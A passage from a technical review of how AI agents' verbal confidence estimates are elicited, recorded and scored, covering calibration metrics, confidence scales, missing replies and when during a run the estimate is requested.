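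The ALFWorld runs show the size of the effect. Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it didn't increase the distance to the goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would complete them without an error, but 62% did. For 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%. The correlation was 0.04 under this labelling rule and 0.40 when a step had to reduce the distance to count as correct.

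Multiplying step confidences also compounds any overconfidence in them. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-32B answered chains of four unrelated questions. Its confidence in single answers had an ECE between 0.16 and 0.20, but the product for the whole chain had an ECE between 0.36 and 0.53. In the one condition where the errors were measurably correlated, compounded overconfidence shifted the estimate by 0.47, while the correlation shifted it by only 0.05. So, at least for short chains, poorly calibrated step confidences distorted the estimate far more than the independence assumption did.

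An agent's confidence in its steps and its confidence in the whole run can err in opposite directions. Over the last ten steps of the 50-step ALFWorld budget, Qwen3.5-9B's step confidence was 31 percentage points too low on average, while its forecast of the run's success was 42 points too high. A researcher who had only the step numbers would have called that agent underconfident.

Under one labelling rule, the step probabilities multiply by construction to give the probability that the whole run succeeds. The rule counts a step as right if the run can still succeed afterwards, so a repairable slip is right and a step that makes failure inevitable is wrong. Nobody can observe this label during the run. Estimating it requires either restarting the agent from that point many times or forecasting whether the run will succeed, which was the original problem. For most studies, it is simpler to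 ask the agent directly how likely the run is to succeed.

### Asking about separate claims and combining them

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) assesses claims about a run's result instead of whether each step was correct. A language model reads the log of the finished run and splits "the run succeeded" into smaller claims that must all hold. For a bug fix, these might be that the reported bug is gone and that the patch introduced no new defects. The model restates general claims in terms of the task, for example that a loop now visits every index exactly once. It then attaches evidence from the log to each claim that it doesn't split further, and labels that evidence as supporting the claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified. An abandoned attempt to run the test suite is labelled "unverified", because it doesn't show that the code is wrong.

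A separate request then asks for the probability of each of these end claims, and the final estimate is their product. In one example, an agent had to enrol an employee in health insurance. The claims about the main task each got between 0.93 and 0.96, which multiplied to 0.71, and further claims about data integrity and company policy brought the estimate down to 0.58. (The run had succeeded.)

King and colleagues tested this on 2,094 runs by agents based on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. The table below shows the results with Qwen-3.8 27B reading the logs. The last column is the score for always stating the benchmark's overall success rate, calculated from the success rates they report.

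| Benchmark | ECE, single number | ECE, graph | AUROC, single number | AUROC, graph | Brier, single number | Brier, graph | Brier, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (office systems) | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SkillsBench (long mixed tasks) | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

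The graphs improve calibration a lot but don't improve discrimination. Their Brier scores are about what a constant guess would get, so most of the gain comes from lowering the average to the right level. That still helps a researcher who has no record of past runs and so doesn't know the success rate. A researcher with a record can get part of the improvement from a simpler correction. When King and colleagues fitted a single scaling parameter on other labelled runs, the ECE of the single number fell to 0.16 on EnterpriseOps-Gym and 0.14 on SkillsBench, though it didn't improve on SWE-bench Verified. The same correction lowered the graphs' ECE to 0.07 and 0.06.

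In the ablations, the gain came from asking about each claim separately and multiplying the confidences. On development runs, asking for one number with advice to reason in claims gave an ECE of 0.38, and building the whole graph before asking for one number gave 0.35. Scoring the claims separately and multiplying gave 0.10. How the confidences were combined made a large difference on the office tasks, where the same claims and confidences gave an ECE of 0.51 when averaged, 0.28 when only the lowest was used, and 0.13 when multiplied.

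Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the claims are independent given the log, which King and colleagues present as an approximation. Without that assumption, even exact probabilities for the claims would only narrow the answer to a range, just as the ten steps at 95% each allowed anything from 50% to 95%. If two claims overlap, multiplying counts the same doubt twice.

Qwen's good calibration may also involve luck. Three judge models all rated GPT-5.6 Sol's graphs as logically sounder than Qwen's, but Sol's estimates were worse calibrated, averaging 15% on EnterpriseOps-Gym, where 39% of runs succeeded. If better graphs give worse probabilities, Qwen's errors may partly cancel each other out.

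Repaired errors can distort these estimates too. In another office task, the agent tried to create a support case with a status that the system didn't allow, got an error message and corrected the status. The graph recorded the violation but not the correction. The claim about following policy got 0.10, and the estimate for a successful run was 0.08. A reader can at least find that mistake by checking the graph, which wouldn't be possible with only the 8% estimate. But the benchmark provides an outcome only for the top claim. A researcher would need a rule and an outcome for each smaller claim to check whether the confidences in them are calibrated.

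### What goes in the record

A usable record has one row for each stated probability. Here is an invented one for two runs of the coding agent:

| Run | Step | Action | Event | Probability | Time stated | Rule for settling the outcome | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | Reads the bug report | The bug is in the date parser | 0.70 | 10:04 | The maintainers' fix changes the parser file | Yes |
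| 12 | 14 | Edits the parser | This run's final patch will pass all hidden tests | 0.80 | 10:11 | Test log after submission | No |
| 12 | 19 | Submits the patch | This run's final patch will pass all hidden tests | 0.85 | 10:16 | Test log after submission | No |
| 13 | 14 | Edits the config loader | This run's final patch will pass all hidden tests | 0.80 | 11:02 | Test log after submission | Yes |
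| 13 | 20 | Submits the patch | A maintainer will merge the patch within seven days | 0.60 | 11:09 | Project page seven days later | Pending |

The probability column should hold the probability of the event in that row, which isn't always the number the agent wrote. The prompt in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* asks for a Yes or No on whether the task succeeded and then for the probability that this guess is right. A reply of "No, 0.9" therefore means a 10% chance of success and must be entered as 0.1, because entering 0.9 would record a confident prediction of failure as one of success.

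If the agent gives no usable number, the cell should stay empty. Hathidara's scoring fills in 0.5 instead. In one test on WebShop, a simulated online shop, his untrained model gave a usable number in only 8% of samples and had an AUROC of 0.50. Because so many samples were tied at 0.5, the AUROC would have been close to 0.5 almost regardless of how well the model could predict outcomes.

The time of each estimate matters because the agent must give the number before it can learn the outcome. If it has already seen the test log, an estimate of 99% is only a report of the result, and a few such rows can make a poor forecaster look excellent. The agent can still give its estimate after finishing the work if the tests remain hidden. The researcher must also write down the event and the rule for deciding whether it occurred before looking at any results. Otherwise, after a failure, the researcher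 may be tempted to decide that the 80% given at step 14 referred only to the edit.

The event should also keep the same wording throughout a study. Suppose an agent states 80% confidence 200 times, 100 times that its latest edit is correct and 100 times that the run will succeed. If 95 of the edits are correct and 65 of the runs succeed, then 160 of the 200 events occur, or 80%, and the pooled ECE is zero. But the agent is 15 points underconfident about its edits and 15 points overconfident about its runs. An analyst can separate the two groups if every row of the log includes the full wording, but a log that contains only "confidence: 80" would make the agent look perfectly calibrated.

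## The wording, scale and output format of the request

After fixing the event, the researcher still has to choose what kind of reply to ask for. For the coding agent, the main choices look like this:

| Format | Request | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| One probability | How likely is it, from 0 to 1, that this patch will pass all hidden tests? | 0.8 |
| A probability for every option | The bug is in the parser, the config loader, the cache or elsewhere. Give each a probability, adding up to 1. | Parser 0.6, loader 0.25, cache 0.1, elsewhere 0.05 |
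| A short list with a remainder | Name the three files most likely to contain the bug, with a probability for each and one for all other files. | dates.py 0.5, config.py 0.2, cache.py 0.1, others 0.2 |
| Yes or no | Will this patch pass all hidden tests? | Yes |
| An interval | Give a range that you are 80% sure contains the number of hidden tests that will fail. | 0 to 3 |

One probability is enough for a patch that either passes or fails, but it leaves out a lot when the question is where a bug is. An agent that gives the parser 0.6 might have one other strong suspect or a dozen weak ones, and asking for a probability for every option shows which. If the bug turns out to be in the config loader, the squared errors in the reply above add up to 0.94, while an agent that also gave the parser 0.6 but split the rest evenly would get 1.15. The two agents would have scored the same if they had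 given a probability only for the parser. The options must not overlap, and they must cover every case.

A repository with thousands of files, or a chess position with forty legal moves, has too many options for an agent to give each one a probability, so a short list is more practical. The list needs an entry for the combined probability of all the other options. If an agent lists the files most likely to contain a bug and their probabilities add up to 0.8, nobody can tell without that entry whether the agent kept 20% for other files or added badly. If the bug is in a file that the agent didn't list, the record contains only the combined probability of all the unlisted files.

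A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish 51% confidence from 99%. Researchers with access to token probabilities can recover the model's confidence from the probability of the answer word, as Kadavath and colleagues did for P(True). *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) compared P(True) with stated confidence for models' own answers. Averaged over the models tested, P(True) had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.80 on four sets of factual questions, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for stated confidence. For GPT-4o, the only commercial model tested, the difference was small (0.73 compared with 0.70), and stated confidence was slightly better calibrated.

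An interval suits a quantity, such as the number of failing tests or the minutes a task will take. About 80% of the intervals an agent gives at 80% confidence should contain the true value. An agent can reach any such target by giving very wide intervals, so their widths matter too. An interval of "0 to 3" failing tests also doesn't give the probability of zero failures, which an engineer needs before merging.

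Most published work asks for one probability, and most of the experiments on wording and scale do the same.

### Round numbers

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for an answer and an integer from 0 to 100. The questions came from MMLU (four-option exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA. The replies piled up on very few numbers:

| Model | Commonest value | Share of replies | Correct at that value | Share of top three values |
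|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 92% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 90% |

No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Xiong and colleagues found the same pattern in models from 2023. Rounded numbers can still be well calibrated, since a reply of 95 is fine if 95% of the answers given that number are correct. But an engineer could not use Gemini's numbers to rank two-thirds of its answers against each other, because all of them have a confidence of 100.

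Dai and Wang then tried scales that should discourage round numbers. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 allowed values are multiples of five, yet 58% to 68% of the replies were multiples of five. Between 9% and 21% of replies also fell well outside the range. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 made the replies cluster even closer to 100. In two open models, the probabilities of the number tokens also favored multiples of five, and the researchers think this comes from how often round numbers occur in training text.

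They also varied the number of steps. The table shows averages over seven models (six for ECE). Meta-d′ and its ratio measure discrimination, and higher is better for both.

| Scale | Meta-d′ | Ratio | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.34 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 0–10 | 1.45 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0–20 | 1.59 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 0–50 | 1.49 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0–100 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

The 0–20 scale performed best for every model, and it also performed best in smaller checks with other sampling settings and reworded prompts. It loses almost no precision, because its 21 steps correspond to the multiples of five on a 0–100 scale, where most replies fall anyway. However, replies still cluster on round numbers. On MMLU, 61% of GPT-5.2's replies on the 0–20 scale were multiples of five, which correspond to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

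The improvement in ECE comes mostly from how ECE groups the replies. Ordinary ECE uses groups of equal width, so many replies of 90 can move to a different group when the scale changes. Dai and Wang also computed ECE on MMLU using groups with equal numbers of replies. For GPT-5.2, moving from 0–100 to 0–20 lowered ECE from 0.082 to 0.054 with equal-width groups, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with equal-count groups. For Llama 4 Maverick, the drop was 0.033 with equal-width groups and 0.003 with equal-count groups.

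The labels on the scale also make calibration hard to interpret. The prompt defined 0 as "no confidence at all". A model that guesses blindly on a four-option question should therefore write 0, but its answer has a 25% chance of being correct. ECE treats that 0 as a probability. Asking for "the probability that the answer is correct" avoids the conflict.

### What meta-d′ measures

The case for the 0–20 scale therefore rests mainly on meta-d′. The measure comes from experiments in which a person decides, for instance, whether a faint pattern tilts left or right, and then rates their confidence. Skill at the task itself is

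$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of right-tilting patterns that the person calls "right", $F$ is the share of left-tilting patterns that they also call "right", and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. A person who calls 84% of the right-tilting patterns and 50% of the left-tilting ones "right" has a $d'$ of about 1.

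If the confidence ratings draw on all the evidence behind the decisions, $d'$ determines how well they can separate correct decisions from errors. Meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the person's confidence ratings. Dividing meta-$d'$ by the person's actual $d'$ gives a ratio of 1 if confidence uses all the evidence and less than 1 if some is lost. The ratio is attractive because it accounts for task difficulty.

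Dai and Wang cite this definition, which Maniscalco and Lau introduced in 2012, but their printed formulas depart from it. Their formulas for $d'$ and meta-d′ can differ only in the confidence cut-off. In both, $H$ is the share of correct answers with confidence above the cut-off, and $F$ is the share of wrong answers above it. Neither quantity therefore measures skill at the task, and if the two cut-offs were the same, the ratio would be exactly 1 for any model, however poor its confidence ratings were. The standard $d'$ doesn't apply to GSM8K because the model writes a number instead of choosing between two categories.

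The statistic the paper calls meta-d′ still measures discrimination at one cut-off. It averages 1.59 on the 0–20 scale and 1.51 on the 0–100 scale. If the curves are normal, as the paper assumes, these averages correspond to AUROCs of about 0.87 and 0.86. Part of this small difference could come from the cut-offs, which Dai and Wang set at 0.9 and 0.95 of every scale. "Above 0.9" means 91 or more on a 0–100 scale, 19 or 20 on a 0–20 scale, and only 10 on a 0–10 scale.

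AUROC needs no cut-off, but the paper gives it only for the 0–100 scale. Either the 0.79 it reports for Gemini 3.1 Pro or some other figure is wrong. That model gave a confidence of 100 to about two-thirds of its answers, including more than half of the wrong ones. With so many ties, its AUROC couldn't exceed about 0.64 on any of the three sets of questions, even if its other ratings ranked the answers perfectly.

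The clustering is well supported and agrees with earlier work. The advantage of the 0–20 scale is small and depends on a doubtful measure, so it is a poor reason to change scales mid-project.

### Other comparisons of scale and wording

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested the 0–20 scale on a different model and found no benefit. GPT-4o mini answered 14,267 factual questions, many of them obscure, and stated its confidence in four formats:

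| Format | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 0 to 20 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 0% to 100% | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Rewording the prompt in four ways made hardly any difference either. But the model is old and small, it got 62% of the questions wrong, and it was so overconfident in every format that a subtle effect of scale would be easy to miss. Zong and colleagues also didn't report how well each format separated correct from wrong answers, the measure on which Dai and Wang claim the main gain.

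Xia and colleagues found a larger effect, but they measured a different property. They asked for confidence in the same answer in seven ways: a probability from 0 to 1, from 0% to 100% and from 0 to 10, a "confidence", a "certainty", a choice among thirteen phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", and the same phrases as lettered options. They converted the replies to a scale from 0 to 1 and computed the standard deviation for each question, which averaged 0.087, or about nine percentage points. When they reworded the request for the answer instead, the average was 0.014.

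Nine points is about as large as the average overconfidence that Michael and colleagues measured across eleven models, so two studies could disagree about whether a model is overconfident only because they phrased the question differently. Much of the variation probably comes from the two versions with phrases, since the replies to the numerical versions agreed better with each other. Larger models were also steadier, and those of up to 32 billion parameters had the most trouble with the lettered phrases. (The "certainty" version, as printed, asks for a number from 0 to 10 although the description says 0 to 1, so that comparison may mix wording with scale.)

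A researcher who compares two models, or the same model before and after training, has to use the same request for both so that differences in the request don't affect the comparison. Consistent confidence numbers across different requests don't prove that the numbers are good, because a model that writes 95% after every answer would be perfectly consistent.

All of these tests used single questions. A researcher who studies agents can check the effect with little extra work by randomly assigning two versions of the request to different runs of the same tasks. If overconfidence differs by ten points between the versions, the researcher should report both numbers.

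### The same answer under different protocols

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) had five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each answer four sets of questions, giving 20 combinations of model and question set. For each question, the model gave a short answer and the probability that it was correct. To isolate the effect of measurement, they then kept the answer, the stated probability and the mark for correctness fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probability.

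In one version, that text was just the question. In another, it was the full prompt that had asked for the answer and the probability.

| Measure (mean of 20 combinations) | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Token probability after the full request | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Stated probability | (frozen) | 0.70 |

Stated confidence therefore beats token probability in the first comparison and loses in the second, although the answers and stated numbers are the same in both. For ECE, the better method switched in 8 of the 20 combinations by more than chance could explain. Larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, showed the same shift. Most of the change in AUROC came from instructions about the answer, such as asking for a short guess, and asking for a probability added almost nothing. A researcher who reports only that "the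 prompt did not ask for confidence" therefore omits the instructions that had the most effect.

Studies have long disagreed about whether stated numbers are better than token probabilities. Those that reached opposite conclusions may have read the token probabilities after different text, so neither conclusion means much until both prompts are known.

Stated confidence also depends on how the answer being judged is worded. Kim and Kang gave the models ready-made answers and asked only for the probability that each was correct. On trivia questions with several accepted answers, switching from one correct form of the answer to another raised confidence by 11 percentage points. The correct reference answer got only 6 points more than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. For an agent that reviews patches, the exact text it sees is therefore part of the measurement, including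 whether it gets the whole file or only the changed lines.

The rule for marking answers matters just as much. A lenient rule counted an answer as correct if it contained the accepted answer or the accepted answer contained it. Requiring an exact match lowered average accuracy from 49% to 39% on three of the four question sets. The stated probabilities stayed the same, so measured overconfidence rose by about 11 points. Measured overconfidence would also rise in a coding study if researchers replaced the project's tests with stricter ones after the agent had given its probabilities.

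Based on their results, Kim and Kang recommend reporting the prompt and settings that produced the answer, the full text that preceded any token probability, how those probabilities were combined, the rule for correctness, and the version of ECE with its groups. They also want a ranking measure such as AUROC reported next to ECE, and they would call a method better only where the confidence intervals support it. If the model rates an answer that somebody else supplied, the report should give the source and the exact wording. For agents, it makes sense to add the full history the agent could see and the program that extracts the number from its reply.

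### Malformed and missing replies

Extracting the number from a reply fails more often than one might expect. In pilot tests by Dai and Wang, about 8% of replies contained a decimal or a range such as "85–90" when the prompt did not ask for an integer. Other replies omit the closing tag, put the number in bold or add a sentence before it. A reply of "1" on a 0–100 scale is worse, because the program parses it without an error and researchers cannot tell whether the agent meant 1% or 100%.

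How often replies follow the required format depends on the model and the format. Kim and Kang repeated their experiment with a 0–100 scale and kept only replies with the required label in front of the number. This kept at least 99% of replies from four models, but 26% from Llama-3-8B. A more lenient program could have recovered some of the rest. In the main experiment, their program took the first number between 0 and 1 when it found no label, which supplied 331 of 19,604 values. This rule can also pick up a number that belongs to the answer, so it is worth repeating the analysis without those values. Kim and Kang did so, and their results barely changed.

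The replies that remain missing are seldom a random sample. In the same experiment, Ministral-3-8B lost 10% of its replies on TruthfulQA, often because a long answer hit the length limit before the model gave the probability. An agent may fail to give a number because its run exhausted its budget, which happens more on hard tasks.

Suppose the coding agent submits 100 patches. It states 90% confidence on 50 of them, and 40 of those pass. It states 60% on another 30, and 15 of those pass. It gives no usable number for the other 20, and only 2 of those pass.

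| Treatment of the 20 missing numbers | Average confidence | Success rate | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the patches out | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.204 |
| Fill in 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.213 |
| Fill in 0 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.183 |

Leaving out the patches that have no stated confidence makes the agent look more successful than it is. Filling in 0.5 records a forecast the agent never made, and that forecast is 40 points too high for these patches. Filling in 0 treats a missing value as certainty of failure, which is roughly right for these patches but would be badly wrong for an agent that merely forgot the tag.

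Both ways of filling in the missing replies raise AUROC from 0.66 to 0.78, because most of the missing replies were for failing patches. The numbers the agent did give are no better at separating good patches from bad ones. The link between missing replies and failure may be useful to the engineer, but it belongs on a separate line of the results. If the missing replies had been spread evenly over good and bad patches, filling in one value would have pulled AUROC towards 0.5, as it did for Hathidara's untrained shopping agent.

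A refusal is different from a formatting error because the agent may be declining for a good reason. Zong and colleagues handled this by asking for a best guess, with a confidence, whenever a model replied "I don't know". Their prompt encouraged such replies by offering points for them. Calibration could then cover either the questions that the model chose to answer or all of them:

| Model | Share answered | ECE, answered | ECE, all | Brier, answered | Brier, all |
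|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 0.147 | 0.104 | 0.206 | 0.186 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 0.308 | 0.332 | 0.308 | 0.326 |
| Llama-3-8B | 45% | 0.497 | 0.446 | 0.496 | 0.423 |

Leaving out the refusals made GPT-5 mini and Llama look worse and Gemini look better, so no general correction would work. Based on the published rates, only about 20% of GPT-5 mini's guesses after a refusal were right, but most had low confidence, and including them improved its calibration. Filling in 0.5 for each of these guesses would have replaced fairly good forecasts with bad ones.

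The best way to handle a missing number is to ask again, using a fixed follow-up that reveals nothing about the outcome, and to label the new reply in the record as a second reply. If that fails, the researcher leaves the cell empty and reports the number of empty cells and the success rate among them. The researcher can also state how much the missing values could change the results. In the example, the 20 missing numbers could have been anything from 0 to 1, so the agent's average confidence on all 100 patches lies between 0.63 and 0.83 and its overconfidence between 6 and 26 percentage points. If that range is too wide to be useful, the researcher needs a better prompt or a better extraction program, because no method of filling in the missing values will help.

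## When the number is requested and which agent gives it

An agent can estimate the probability that its patch will pass the hidden tests before it opens a file, halfway through the work, or with the finished patch in front of it. The event is the same each time, but the information and the use of the number differ:

| Time of the request | Information available | What the engineer can decide |
|---|---|---|
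| Before work starts | The task description and the repository | Whether to attempt the task, with which model and on what budget |
| During the run | Also the actions so far and their results | Whether to let the agent continue, stop it or step in |
| After completion | Also the finished patch | Whether to merge the patch, review it or try again |

Kaddour and colleagues define the quantity as

$$P(\mathrm{IS}) = \Pr(\text{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid \mathcal{I})$$

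where $t$ is the task, $M$ is the model the agent runs on and $\mathcal{I}$ is the information available at the time of the request. (IS stands for "I succeed".)

In theory, later estimates should be better. Take a forecaster that always states the correct probability given what it can see, and let $\mathcal{I}'$ contain everything in $\mathcal{I}$ and more. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\Pr(Y=1\mid\mathcal{I}'))^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\Pr(Y=1\mid\mathcal{I}))^2\big]$$

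so its expected Brier score can only improve or stay the same. Its average estimate over many tasks should also stay put, because at every stage that average equals the success rate. If an agent's average confidence climbs or sinks steadily during its runs, some of its estimates must be miscalibrated, and a researcher can see this without knowing a single outcome.

### One hundred tasks, six estimates

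Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempt 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically need changes to about four files. Separate agents running the same model estimated each attempt's chance of success. These assessors could read files, search the code and look at its history, but they couldn't change anything. Before the attempt, they saw only the task and the repository. During it, they saw the record of the run so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps, and afterwards the finished patch. In a last variant, they had to look for bugs in the patch before giving a number.

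| Average estimate | Success rate | Before | 25% | 50% | 75% | After | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Average confidence on the same tasks varies a lot with when the agents are asked. Claude's assessors averaged 64% before the work, 17% when three-quarters of it was done, and 61% for the finished patches. The 17% may be low simply because an unfinished patch looks like a bad one.

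The ability to tell successes from failures was poor at every stage:

| AUROC | Before | 25% | 50% | 75% | After | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For all three models, the estimates made before the work have a slightly higher AUROC than the ordinary estimates made after it, although the later assessors had strictly more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the assessor from how hard the task is. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work, the assessor gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, that the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting without looking it up. After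 seeing a tidy patch, the assessor gave 82%, but the patch failed.

The statistical evidence is much weaker than the anecdote. The 95% confidence interval for Claude runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it, and the intervals for GPT overlap even more. The difference is in the same direction for all three models, but this adds little evidence. Three independent comparisons would all point the same way a quarter of the time by chance, and these three aren't independent because they use the same tasks. The safer conclusion is that seeing the patch didn't produce the clear improvement one would expect.

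Confidence falls sharply during the run, but the fall is mostly useless for predicting which tasks will succeed. Confidence fell on 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's, but average confidence on the tasks that would succeed stayed within five points of the average on those that would fail. Claude's confidence fell further on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points). Gemini may be an exception, with an AUROC of 0.64 in the second half of the run, but it had only 22 successes, so that figure is uncertain by about 0.14 in either direction.

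None of the published Brier scores for estimates made before or after the work is better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. Combining the two estimates for each task didn't help with this either. For GPT, taking the higher estimate ranked patches better than taking the lower one (AUROC 0.68 versus 0.57) but was less well calibrated (ECE 0.44 versus 0.32).

### Agents that rate their own progress

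Kaddour and colleagues' assessors read about another agent's work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked the agent doing the work for the number. They tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of bug fixes. After every tool call, each agent estimated its chance of resolving the issue, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its patch.

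All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call for just four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off). For the Sonnet models, AUROC rose early and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence at first rose faster on tasks they would solve than on tasks they would fail, which separated the two groups, but confidence on the failed tasks later caught up.

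Confidence therefore rose during the run for Anthropic's Sonnet agents and fell sharply for the Opus assessors. The models and tasks differ, but so does who gives the number, and an agent may be more confident in its own unfinished work than a reader of the log would be. Nobody seems to have tested this by having both rate the same runs at many points.

Barkan and colleagues also asked models for estimates before they began any work, on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, and most had an AUROC above chance. They had to switch off the models' reasoning for this test, because a reasoning model can solve a short task in its reasoning and then "predict" that it will succeed. This is less of a problem on longer tasks that need tools, since the model can't complete them by reasoning alone.

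An agent can also have its past results before it starts. Barkan and colleagues gave the models a series of nine tasks and told them how they had done on each one they attempted. Some models lowered their estimates, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. But every model's average estimate stayed above 50%, although the tasks were chosen so that each model could solve half.

For web research, timing made a much bigger difference. AUROC rose from about 0.60 halfway through a run to 0.85 at the end, but in their main request, Li and colleagues asked only how likely the current step was to find relevant information. They therefore also asked one model, Qwen3.5-122B, whether the current line of work would lead to the right answer. Its estimates were still weak early and improved sharply at the end, both when the request came inside the run and when it came in a separate call after each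 step. At least for that model, the wording alone doesn't explain the weak early estimates.

They also tested agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal:

| AUROC on Terminal-Bench | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The same three models had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.60 halfway through web research. Li and colleagues think the difference arises because terminal commands leave lasting changes, while a web search can be dropped without consequences. In line with this, they detected a change of approach in 50% of terminal runs and 87% of runs on their main web benchmark.

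These final AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87 are far above the 0.51 to 0.58 for Kaddour and colleagues' assessors of finished patches. One likely reason is that the terminal agents had run commands and seen the output, whereas the assessors could only read. But the tasks and models also differed, and no study has varied these factors one at a time, so it is too early to conclude that agents judge their own work better than outside reviewers do.

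An engineer who wants to stop bad runs early needs to know what share of the runs she stops would have failed, which an AUROC doesn't give. Overall, 62% of the web research runs failed. If she had stopped every run with confidence below 80% at the halfway point, 68% of the stopped runs would have been failures. When confidence was taken at the end instead, 95% of the runs below the same cut-off had failed, but they made up fewer than half of all failures. Li and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues placed their checkpoints using the final length of each run, which she can't know while it is in progress. A live system would have to use a fixed number of steps or a share of the budget.

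### Asking for bugs first

In their last variant, Kaddour and colleagues told the assessor that its job was to find problems. It had to explore the code, look for edge cases and gaps, and report what it found before giving a probability. One failed patch was meant to add a new identifier to a library catalogue. The ordinary assessor saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The assessor looking for bugs followed the data further, noticed that another function would drop the new field from the output, and gave it 25%.

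ECE fell from 0.42 in the ordinary review to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini, and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of failing patches given a confidence of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. The search took about twice as many steps and cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

The assessors were all far too confident, so anything that lowered their estimates would have reduced ECE, even if they had found nothing. To separate a general drop in confidence from new information, Kaddour and colleagues measured how much the bug-finding request lowered each estimate, then averaged the drops separately for patches that passed and patches that failed. Suppose an assessor gives good patches 80% and bad ones 70%. If the request lowers both by 20 points, calibration improves but the gap is still 10 points. If it lowers good patches by 5 points and bad ones by 25, the gap grows to 30.

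| Model | Average fall, passing patches | Average fall, failing patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT, the request only lowered the numbers. For Gemini and Claude, it seems to have added some information, although neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09). The gap alone could mislead, because an assessor can increase it by spreading its numbers more widely without changing the order of the patches. That explanation is less likely here because AUROC moved in the same direction.

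If the request only shifts the numbers, arithmetic can do the same job for free. Platt scaling replaces each estimate $p$ with

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bp)}}$$

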